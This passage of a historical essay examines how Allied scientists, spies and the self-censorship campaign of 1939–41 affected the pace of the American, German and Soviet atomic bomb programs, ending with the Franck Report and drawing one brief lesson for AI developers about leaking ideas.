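| No British scientists in the American program | The United States still beats Germany | Lee |
| One influential person acts differently | Up to a year or more | Ord |
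| No British advocacy | The United States might not have started a crash program | Wellerstein |
| No advocacy or participation by scientists, and so no wartime program | Perhaps a decade | Critics of the physicists |

Almost all the claims in this table can be true together. For example, the letter could have made no difference while the scientists as a group made a very large one. Two disagreements remain. One is whether American scientists were about to persuade their own government in late 1941, in which case British advocacy saved only months. The other is how long a government facing the Soviet Union instead of Germany would have waited before paying for a bomb. The claim of a decade holds only if the American scientists were not about to succeed and that government would have waited a long time.

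### Was it reasonable to join?

Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, Einstein's staying out of it would have made little difference. Frisch and Peierls had more reason to wonder about their own role, because their calculation mattered more than the letter did.

The physicists were right that Germany had a program. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany controlled uranium mines and the main heavy water plant, in Norway. At that stage its government was more committed than the American one. But the physicists were wrong to expect the program to keep growing. Scholars still disagree about how close Germany could have come to a bomb. Ord considers the threat serious even with hindsight, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the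 bomb, while Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's technical and economic means.

Nobody in London or Washington could have settled that in 1940. Waiting for proof was risky because a bomb would take a long time to build, so a country that wanted an answer to a rival's bomb had to start early. The work took much longer than the several months that Frisch and Peierls allowed for the uranium. Ord judges that racing was a reasonable way to prevent Hitler from being the only one with the weapon. He adds that it had a somewhat predictable drawback, because signs of American work slightly sped up the German program. Racing may have made a German bomb a little more likely while making a German monopoly less likely.

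Frisch also considered keeping quiet. He later explained that he didn't because Britain was at war and the idea was "reasonably obvious", so some German had very probably had it too. This argument from replaceability was weaker than he thought, because American physicists had missed the fast-neutron bomb and Ord thinks the German program probably never considered it. Frisch and Peierls may have had an idea that their enemies would not have reached in time. But they couldn't find out without alerting someone, and if they had kept quiet and been wrong, Britain would have had no reply to a German bomb.

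The decision to start a crash program deserves more criticism than the decision to investigate. In 1939 and 1940, joining meant helping to find out whether a bomb was possible, at a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars. By 1942 Bush was asking for $400 million, partly because of a German lead that nobody had confirmed. Frisch and Peierls had suggested two years earlier how intelligence officers might check. Ord is surprised that the Allies did so little spying on the German project, given how much they feared it and how hard they worked to sabotage its heavy water supply. It was reasonable to start before they had the evidence, but much less reasonable to put so little effort into getting it while the program grew.

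### The missile gap

American analysts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, before the United States had successfully tested one. Sputnik followed in October. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that the country was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. A force that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

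Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist, spent the summer of 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and soon joined permanently. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he describes working seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He declined the generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He and his colleagues believed, much as Rotblat had in 1939, that a credible threat of retaliation was the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

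The 1961 intelligence estimate of only four Soviet missiles showed that Khrushchev's government had passed up the crash effort that would have been its best chance of disarming the United States. This did not fit Ellsberg's assumption that Soviet leaders were bent on conquest as Hitler had been. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem and had made the world less safe.

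The missile gap, like the fear of Germany, had some basis in fact. The Soviet Union had tested its missile first and could have built many more. In both cases the rival had at least the beginnings of the technology but secretly decided not to hurry, and its opponents feared the worst. The evidence was easier to get in 1961, because reconnaissance satellites could photograph launch sites, while nothing comparable could show what German physicists were doing in 1942. The Army and the Navy had doubted the Air Force's numbers with little effect. Secrecy also slowed the correction, because the government classified the new estimate so highly that many people working on the problem could not see it.

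Critics of the missile buildup argue that the false alarm brought large American missile forces forward by about five years. The alarm certainly contributed, but it can't have been the only cause, because most of the buildup came after the government learned that the gap did not exist. The Soviet Union had only four missiles, but by then the American armed services had plans and the manufacturers had contracts that didn't depend on the size of the Soviet force.

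## How American and British work sped up the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union also began its crash program out of fear of a rival, but its rival actually had a bomb. By then Soviet spies had been collecting British and American secrets for almost four years. The Allied programs sped up the Soviet one in four ways: spies stole designs, the US government published a description of its methods, Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and the American monopoly alarmed Stalin. The usual estimates of the time saved include only the effect of spying.

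Soviet physicists could make good use of stolen secrets because they had already worked on the same problems. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used a paper Peierls had published to calculate that the critical mass for a bomb would be about 10 kilograms. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish the result. The historian David Holloway, who later interviewed Khariton and other Soviet scientists, describes this in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

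### What Moscow learned, and when

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Soviet leaders received it at about the same time as the American scientists, according to Ord, but did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb would take years. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, also suspected that the report was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources.

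A year later, after reports of German work on a bomb, Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether one was possible. Its head, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, read the MAUD report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

In March 1943, when Kurchatov had about 20 scientists, spies supplied two important facts. The first was that a reactor could run on natural uranium. Soviet physicists had considered only even mixtures of uranium and moderator, and had calculated in 1940 that these would need enriched uranium. Once they knew that the Allies were using natural uranium, they tried other arrangements and almost immediately found, without needing a blueprint, that separate lumps of uranium would work. The second fact was that a bomb could be made from plutonium. American physicists had published a paper in 1940 on neptunium, the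 element that decays into plutonium, but the Soviets noticed it only after the spies had alerted them to the subject.

The most detailed information came from Los Alamos. *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, an Associated Press article in The Spokesman-Review, reports that in late 1944 Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, wrote down the principle of implosion and gave it to a friend, who took it to a Soviet officer in New York. By October 1945 David Greenglass, a machinist, had described the explosive lenses that direct the blast inward, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group, had described the whole bomb. Fuchs also reported that plutonium from a reactor splits spontaneously, which the Soviets could not have measured themselves because they had no plutonium. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were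 under pressure to finish quickly.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He suggested promising lines of research, and they repeated the work themselves, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's history of the program. Some of them attributed his suggestions to remarkable intuition. When his sources became known in the 1990s, Russian scientists and intelligence officers argued bitterly over who deserved the credit.

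The alliance with Britain helped the Americans build a bomb, but it also made the bomb's secrets easier to steal. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that for a couple of years most of Moscow's successes in atomic espionage came through the British program. Fuchs reached Los Alamos through that program. The Americans accepted a British assurance that he was trustworthy and made no inquiries of their own, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress.

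Even with all this information, the Soviet program stayed small. Holloway thinks at most about 1,000 people worked on it in early 1945. In May, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for another 400 people for the main laboratory. By then, Soviet intelligence had reported that the Americans would soon test a bomb.

### Proof and fear

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the country's highest priority. It set up a special committee of nine members, including two scientists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, though Kapitsa soon left. "Ask for whatever you like," Stalin told Kurchatov. The war had killed some 26 million Soviet citizens and devastated the west of the country, but by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the program. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, mostly in Eastern Europe. More than 200,000 worked in construction,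 and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants.

Ord explains that proof mattered so much because a government that paid for a bomb program before August 1945 risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. After the bombings, it knew that a large enough effort would succeed. Beria's suspicion that the intelligence was false also became much harder to maintain.

Hiroshima was frightening as well as informative, and the two effects are hard to separate. Stalin expected the United States to use its monopoly to shape the postwar settlement. He may have decided to hurry even before the bombing. Truman told him at the Potsdam conference in July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and three Soviet officials who were there recalled Stalin saying afterward that the Soviet project would have to speed up. But the decree came only after Hiroshima, and Holloway thinks the bombing surprised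 Stalin. If Holloway is right, a successful test alone might have produced a smaller or slower response.

Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published Henry Smyth's official account of the Manhattan Project. General Groves wanted it partly to set out what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The account described enrichment, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped most countries but was of little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of it and used it mainly to check what their spies had told them.

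The one exception was a sentence in the first edition about how "poisoning", in which fission products absorb neutrons, had nearly stopped the American production reactors from working. The editors deleted it from the next edition. The Russian translators worked mainly from that later edition but restored the sentence, as Wellerstein recounts on his blog Restricted Data. They had evidently compared the two texts, and the deletion had drawn their attention to the secret.

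### How much time did the spies save?

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviets are between one and two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, suggests two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of from Smyth's account in August 1945. Oppenheimer and Groves each thought that Fuchs alone had saved the Soviets about a year. The Joint Committee put the combined effect of Fuchs, Greenglass and two other physicists at 18 months or more. It reasoned that the United States would have been at least that much further along if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. Holloway suggests a somewhat larger effect, estimating that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, about one and a half to three years later than it did.

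These are all judgments, and some rest on weak reasoning. Rhodes's two years came when Kurchatov had few people and very little uranium, so they were worth much less than two years of a crash program. Fuchs's disclosure of the best method of enriching uranium, which the Joint Committee emphasized, can't have done much to bring forward the first Soviet test in August 1949, because that bomb used plutonium and the Soviets produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

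The Soviets also needed uranium and factories, which stolen documents could not provide. In August 1945 their government did not know where it would get enough uranium. A team including Khariton had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov thought this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. Large deposits were also found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947. The bomb shocked the Americans, but it came two years later than he had promised, partly because problems at the plutonium plant closed its first reactor for a year.

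These delays reduce the likely value of the implosion secrets. The Soviets had a detailed description of the bomb almost four years before they tested one, and could have spent much of that time working out their own design while they waited for plutonium. If they had failed, they could have built the simpler uranium bomb, though not before 1951, so Holloway's date looks reasonable even in that case. The earlier discovery that natural uranium would work in a reactor may have been more valuable, because everything else on the plutonium route depended on it, but the Soviets would have learned of it from Smyth's account in 1945.

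### Fuchs and Hall

Fuchs and Hall tried to change the balance of power from inside the Allied program. Fuchs was a communist who had fled the Nazis. Peierls recruited him to work in Birmingham in 1941, and when Fuchs learned what the work was for, he contacted the Soviets on his own initiative. In his 1950 confession he said that at the time he had complete confidence in Soviet policy and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death.

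In an extract published in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs recalled that he at first meant to tell the Soviets only that the work was going on. They asked for details, and he agreed. He thought the worst thing he had done was to reveal the principle of the plutonium bomb. After the war he began to doubt Soviet policy and held some information back, but he kept passing secrets until early 1949.

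Hall's reasons were closer to those of a safety-motivated researcher. In a statement published in 1997, he wrote that he had worried about an American monopoly on the bomb if a depression followed the war. He did not admit to any particular act of spying. His wife, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, recalled him saying in 1947 that the United States might have become "a very reactionary power" and used a monopoly to dictate to the rest of the world.

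Their admirers think they succeeded. The journalist David Lindorff, whose book on Hall is the subject of ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), argues that Hall and Fuchs ended the American nuclear monopoly and made mutual deterrence possible, and that Hall may have saved the world. But if the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 anyway, they only made deterrence possible a few years sooner. Lindorff's case then depends on whether the Soviet bomb prevented an American nuclear attack in those years. It may have given the United States one more reason not to use its own bombs in the Korean War, which began in 1950, but it may equally have made Stalin more willing to support that war.

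There is better evidence of the harms. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the 1949 test alarmed the Americans before the Soviet Union had enough bombs to matter militarily, and Stalin did not feel secure afterward. Fuchs also let the Soviets know how few bombs the Americans had, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947. This made it harder for the United States to intimidate Stalin, which Hall would have wanted, but it also made it less risky for Stalin to take a hard line over Germany and Eastern Europe.

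Hall was more replaceable than Fuchs, because Fuchs and Greenglass soon supplied the same secret in more detail. But Beria distrusted his own spies, so a second or third source who confirmed the others may have been more useful than usual. Neither Hall nor Fuchs could take back the information after learning more about the government he was helping. Hall's fear of a monopoly was reasonable, but he acted on it by strengthening a dictatorship whose use of the bomb he could not influence.

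### Would the Soviets have built one anyway?

Most Allied scientists never passed anything to Moscow, and many had joined the bomb effort to stop Hitler from having the only bomb. But spies stole their discoveries, and Ord concludes with hindsight that their technical work did quite a lot to speed up the Soviet bomb and to push the world quickly into a cold war.

If the Allies had built no bomb at all, Stalin would probably still have paid for one eventually, but nobody knows when. He expected another great war in twenty or thirty years and was already investing in rockets, radar and jets. The usual reply is that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb within a few years regardless, because it had excellent physicists and, as Holloway is confident, Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. But Holloway's estimate of 1951 or 1952 is for a Soviet program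 without spying. It still assumes the bombing of Hiroshima, which was the reason for the crash program. Without an Allied bomb, Stalin would have had a small laboratory project, a ruined country and no proof that the expense would pay off.

Ord's claim about the bomb is therefore well supported, and the Allied program as a whole probably sped up the Soviet bomb by more than one to two years. The claim about the Cold War is weaker. The Allies were quarreling over Poland before Hiroshima, and Holloway thinks the bomb contributed to the breakdown of the alliance, but it was not the only cause.

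### How long the lead lasted

American officials expected to stay ahead for longer than they did. Groves told Congress that the Soviets would need twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s. The first intelligence estimate, from October 1946, was much closer. It predicted that the Soviets would be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA.

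In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. To use a lead this way, a country has to know how long the lead is, and the Americans did not know how long theirs was. British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, five months after the Soviet test, so the American government learned about the most damaging leak only after its monopoly had ended.

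Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British programs reached the Soviets between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He argues that an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's should expect its ideas to leak about as quickly, and would have almost no time for safety research if it waited until its systems were nearly finished. It would therefore have to do that research during development.

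The Soviet case is slightly more encouraging, because the Americans kept their lead in working bombs for about four years even though they lost much of their lead in knowledge. The Soviets still needed uranium, reactors and plants, which spies could not send to Moscow. A lead that depends on ideas alone would probably be shorter. A leader that wants time for caution also has a reason not to show its rivals that the technology works. The United States showed that the bomb worked when it attacked Hiroshima, three weeks after its first test.

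## Withholding results: the physicists' secrecy of 1939 to 1941

Before the war, physicists published their results within weeks, and Germans read the same journals as everyone else. A physicist who feared a German bomb could therefore continue the research without publishing it, a middle course between joining a bomb program and refusing to. This might slow Germany without slowing the physicist's own side, which in the race model would widen the lead. It could fail if someone else found the same result and published it.

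In 1935, before the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes the cool reception he got from British physicists. They disliked secrecy, and they thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

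### The campaign of 1939

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he wanted physicists to keep quiet about whether it released the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise this with Enrico Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" In his "Reminiscences" in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

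On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was likely to look for the same neutrons. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the New York physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about uranium, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

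By then Szilard and Fermi had each found the neutrons too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

When the French note appeared, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can work. He also thought Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy if Columbia kept withholding its results, since the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

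While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, cabled Halban a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen. A team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The organizers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, but they still needed the French to agree.

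Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie team's work. This was a misunderstanding, because the Carnegie team had seen only the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish anyway.

He and his colleagues had other reasons. He believed in open science, and they thought that a bomb was many years away and that nuclear power would come first. If someone else published before them, they might have trouble raising money for their work on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, or that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan.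 Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too, partly because of another misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the results had leaked. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, after getting a promise of secrecy. The participants could not easily see who was keeping the agreement, so they mistook harmless news for signs that it had failed.

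One refusal was enough to undo the agreement because physicists in New York and Paris had the same result. If the Paris group published, Columbia's silence would not keep the result secret, and its physicists would lose the credit.

On April 22 the French team reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The Columbia physicists had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Many physicists now took the possibility seriously. In Britain, George Thomson, who later chaired the MAUD Committee, decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that the first country to use the new explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission on April 29. The French paper may also have prompted the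 letters that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about this time.

Weart calls the campaign's failure disastrous and says it nearly succeeded. Success would probably have achieved less than he implies, since several physicists had already thought of a chain reaction independently. But detecting the neutrons took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source, and only the Paris and Columbia groups were trying at the time. If the French had agreed, the German program might have started some months later. The British program might have started later too, unless Thomson had seen the manuscripts.

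### The second attempt

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked Briggs's Uranium Committee to organize secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up papers that could establish their reputations. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

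Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a graphite reactor and asked the editor not to print them yet. He also threatened to publish them unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In March Einstein wrote that the paper would appear unless someone held it up, and Alexander Sachs forwarded the letter to Roosevelt. Szilard wanted to slow the Germans by withholding results, but he also wanted to speed up the American program.

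That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Graphite can serve as a moderator only if it absorbs very few, and they found that it absorbs few enough. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi "really lost his temper". But Pegram had changed his mind about secrecy since 1939, and Fermi withheld the result at his request.

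In late May Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner had worked out that a reactor would produce what is now called plutonium, and that plutonium would undergo fission. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and persuaded Turner to delay publishing.

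On June 15, however, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not seen the discovery's connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a system to prevent such mistakes. He asked journal editors to send him all papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a few researchers. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

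Breit's plan avoided several problems that had defeated Szilard's. The French could no longer veto it, since German troops were overrunning their country. As a member of the National Academy of Sciences, Breit had a standing with editors that Szilard, an unemployed refugee, had lacked. He also promised that papers would eventually appear with their original dates, which protected the credit of physicists who withheld their work. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that in March 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* still had 18 withheld articles and letters, including two from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium. Many of them, including those two, appeared that April.

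How much the secrecy achieved depended on whether rivals could find the same things for themselves:

| Result | What its discoverers did | What German and Soviet physicists knew |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission, spring 1939 | Published | Both could read it in *Nature* |
| Carbon's absorption of neutrons, April 1940 | Withheld | Soviet physicists found and published good figures; German physicists got a figure that was too high |
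| Plutonium as a bomb material, May 1940 | Withheld | German physicists had the idea by July 1940; Soviet physicists learned of it from spies in 1943 |
| Neptunium, June 1940 | Published | German physicists made their own by May 1941; Soviet physicists overlooked the paper until 1943 |

Turner's silence could not have delayed Germany much, because physicists there had the same idea within about two months. It may have kept the idea from the Soviets for longer, because a paper with his title would have been harder to overlook than one about neptunium. But the Soviet government was doing so little nuclear work before 1943 that the silence probably didn't delay its program much either.

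### Did silence about graphite mislead Germany?

The best case for secrecy is Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be a useful moderator. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

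In the usual version of this story, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's paper would have corrected. Werner Heisenberg said in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment. Others blamed Bothe for overlooking traces of boron, an element that absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute both that there was a mistake and that it mattered. They compared American records with the German program's reports, 394 of which survive, and used modern data to recalculate both sides' measurements.

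Bothe and Jensen built a graphite sphere 110 centimeters across and measured how far slow neutrons spread through it. This distance, the diffusion length L, gives the absorption:

σₐ = 1/(3N²σₛL²)

Here N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, and σₐ and σₛ, measured in barns, express how likely an atom is to absorb or scatter a neutron. Bothe found a diffusion length of 36 centimeters, which gave an absorption of 9.2 thousandths of a barn, or millibarns. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns for pure carbon. To see how much of the difference came from impurities, Bothe burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. He attributed the other 7.5 to the carbon itself.

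Park and colleagues identify two problems with Bothe's work. First, like Fermi and Heisenberg, he used a scattering value of about 4 barns instead of the correct 4.93. Since the formula divides by this number, the error made the absorption look about a fifth too high. Second, much of the boron escaped when the graphite burned, so testing the ash made the graphite seem purer than it was. Scientists did not fully understand why until the 1950s.

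To check this, Park and colleagues simulated the sphere with about seven boron atoms per million and a trace of cadmium, the impurities that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had measured in the same graphite. They got 7.7 millibarns, almost exactly what Bothe's data give with the correct scattering value. Even 1 percent air would have raised the figure to 17.7, so Heisenberg's explanation cannot be right.

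Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon, but his measurement was roughly right for the graphite he had. That graphite was among the purest that German industry made in quantity, yet it contained more boron than any of the graphites Fermi considered. With the same corrections, Fermi's graphites had absorption cross sections between 4.1 and 5.5 millibarns. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor would stop multiplying neutrons if the cross section reached 7.8 millibarns. A reactor made of Bothe's graphite would have been impractically large.

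Hanle suspected boron as early as April 1941, although Bothe apparently never heard about it directly. The German army distributed reports only to those it thought needed them, so in this case secrecy hurt the German program. But the army itself mentioned the boron in its review of February 1942 and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

Park and colleagues argue that this was a reasonable decision. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Germany had stopped receiving it from America in January 1940. Coke from coal contained more impurities, and the steel industry needed it. By 1942 the army was supporting only work that would soon be useful in the war.

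The American experience supports them. Fermi's group had the secret number from April 1940, but in early 1941 Szilard still thought beryllium or heavy water looked more promising. In January 1941 Fermi burned some graphite and, like Bothe, was puzzled that boron seemed to be missing from the ash. An American manufacturer declined to do the research needed to remove the boron. The breakthrough came in the winter of 1941–42, when two physicists visited a company in Pennsylvania that was using unusually pure petroleum coke from a nearby refinery. The government then gave the graphite the highest wartime priority, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Fermi's number was also partly luck. His 3.0 millibarns was close to the modern value for pure carbon, but he had measured ordinary commercial graphite, which should have given a higher result.

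Some evidence points the other way. After the war, a former Siemens factory director told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for research at any time, but nobody had asked. Park and colleagues suspect that the director meant a heat treatment that does not remove boron. In its review, the German army also gave Bothe's measurement as a reason for rejecting carbon. If Fermi had published in 1940, German physicists would have had more reason to keep looking for pure carbon while the army was still interested. Joos and Hanle had already found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron. But a reactor needed hundreds of tons, and Park and colleagues consider coke the only economical source on that scale.

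Publication might not have helped the Germans even that much. Soviet physicists published good data on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed it noticed. The secrecy also left an ally in error, since British physicists had dismissed graphite too and learned of their mistake from the Americans only later.

### What the silence gave away

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and a colleague reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, but no American responded. Two years later Flerov, now a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear research had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research and build a bomb. According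 to Scientific Russia, a Russian science website, the government recalled him from the front in 1943, after its spies confirmed the Western work.

Flerov was right, but his letter probably did not change much. Moscow had received a summary of the British program seven months earlier and done nothing with it. Some Soviet scientists had also wanted a bomb program before Flerov wrote. In February 1941 the physicist Victor Maslov made a last attempt to persuade the government to start one, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. Flerov's discovery gave the government another reason to believe its spies. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have hidden the disappearance of so many well-known names.

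The secrecy lasted much longer than the physicists intended. Wellerstein told Grace that he considers the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it got physicists thinking about security and led to the first serious system for reviewing their papers. Civilian officials later took over this system, and then the Army did. Szilard and Teller both later argued for open publication.

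Grace's study of Szilard concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German program, on average across the ways events might have gone. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, she adds that this may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard could not have known in the spring of 1940 that this would happen. Nobody at Columbia knew how much boron German graphite contained, and the main drawback for Fermi of withholding the carbon measurement was a delayed paper.

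## The Franck Report, the petitions and the decision to use the bomb

By 1945 the Army decided who could know what the physicists had discovered, but some physicists still hoped to influence what the government did with it. In June and July they wrote the Franck Report and several petitions. Their efforts were a direct test of the claim that researchers can influence a technology's direction by joining the program that develops it, because they had helped build the bomb and said what they wanted before the first one fell on Japan.

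The effort began at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the part of the Manhattan Project that had built the first reactor. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), the laboratory had largely solved its main problems by then, so its scientists had time to discuss the postwar world while Los Alamos was still rushing to finish the bombs. Germany's surrender on May 8 had ended the danger that brought many of the Chicago scientists into the project, and they now feared a nuclear arms race.

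### What the Franck Report argued

Seven Chicago scientists put this fear into a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. James Franck, a German-born physicist with a Nobel Prize, chaired the group, which included Szilard. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later said that its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan came from Franck and Szilard.

*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began from the premise that the American monopoly could not last. It argued that British scientists already knew most of the basic science, and that Soviet physicists had understood enough in 1940 to retrace the American steps within a few years. It added that the United States could not corner the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would very probably find some of its own.

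They also thought there was no defense. A larger American arsenal might not deter an enemy who could hide bombs in every major city and set them off at once. The only protection they could suggest was to scatter the country's people and factories so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. They admitted this would be staggeringly difficult, and raised it to show what the country would face without an international agreement.

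The committee believed that only such an agreement could prevent a race. Every great power, including the Soviet Union, had reason to dread nuclear war, so the obstacle was a lack of trust rather than desire. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust, it argued, because other countries would hardly believe that a nation wanted to abolish a weapon it had built in secret and used without warning. The committee compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Polls showed that Americans opposed using gas even if it would shorten the war.

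Franck and his colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries joined in supervising it. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum.

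If an agreement looked hopeless, however, the committee advised the government to avoid even a demonstration for as long as it could, because the race would start as soon as the United States revealed the bomb. Other countries would then enter the race reluctantly, without knowing that a bomb would work. Meanwhile, the United States could develop reactors that turned common uranium and thorium into bomb material, which the committee thought would provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. The committee recognized that Congress might not pay for work that nobody could see, and that leaks might start the race anyway and make other countries more suspicious.

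On this reasoning, a surprise attack was a mistake whether or not agreement was possible. The committee gave much less attention to the war itself. It doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender, because ordinary bombing would already have reduced the largest cities to ashes. It did not estimate how many people would die if the war went on.

### How well the forecast held up

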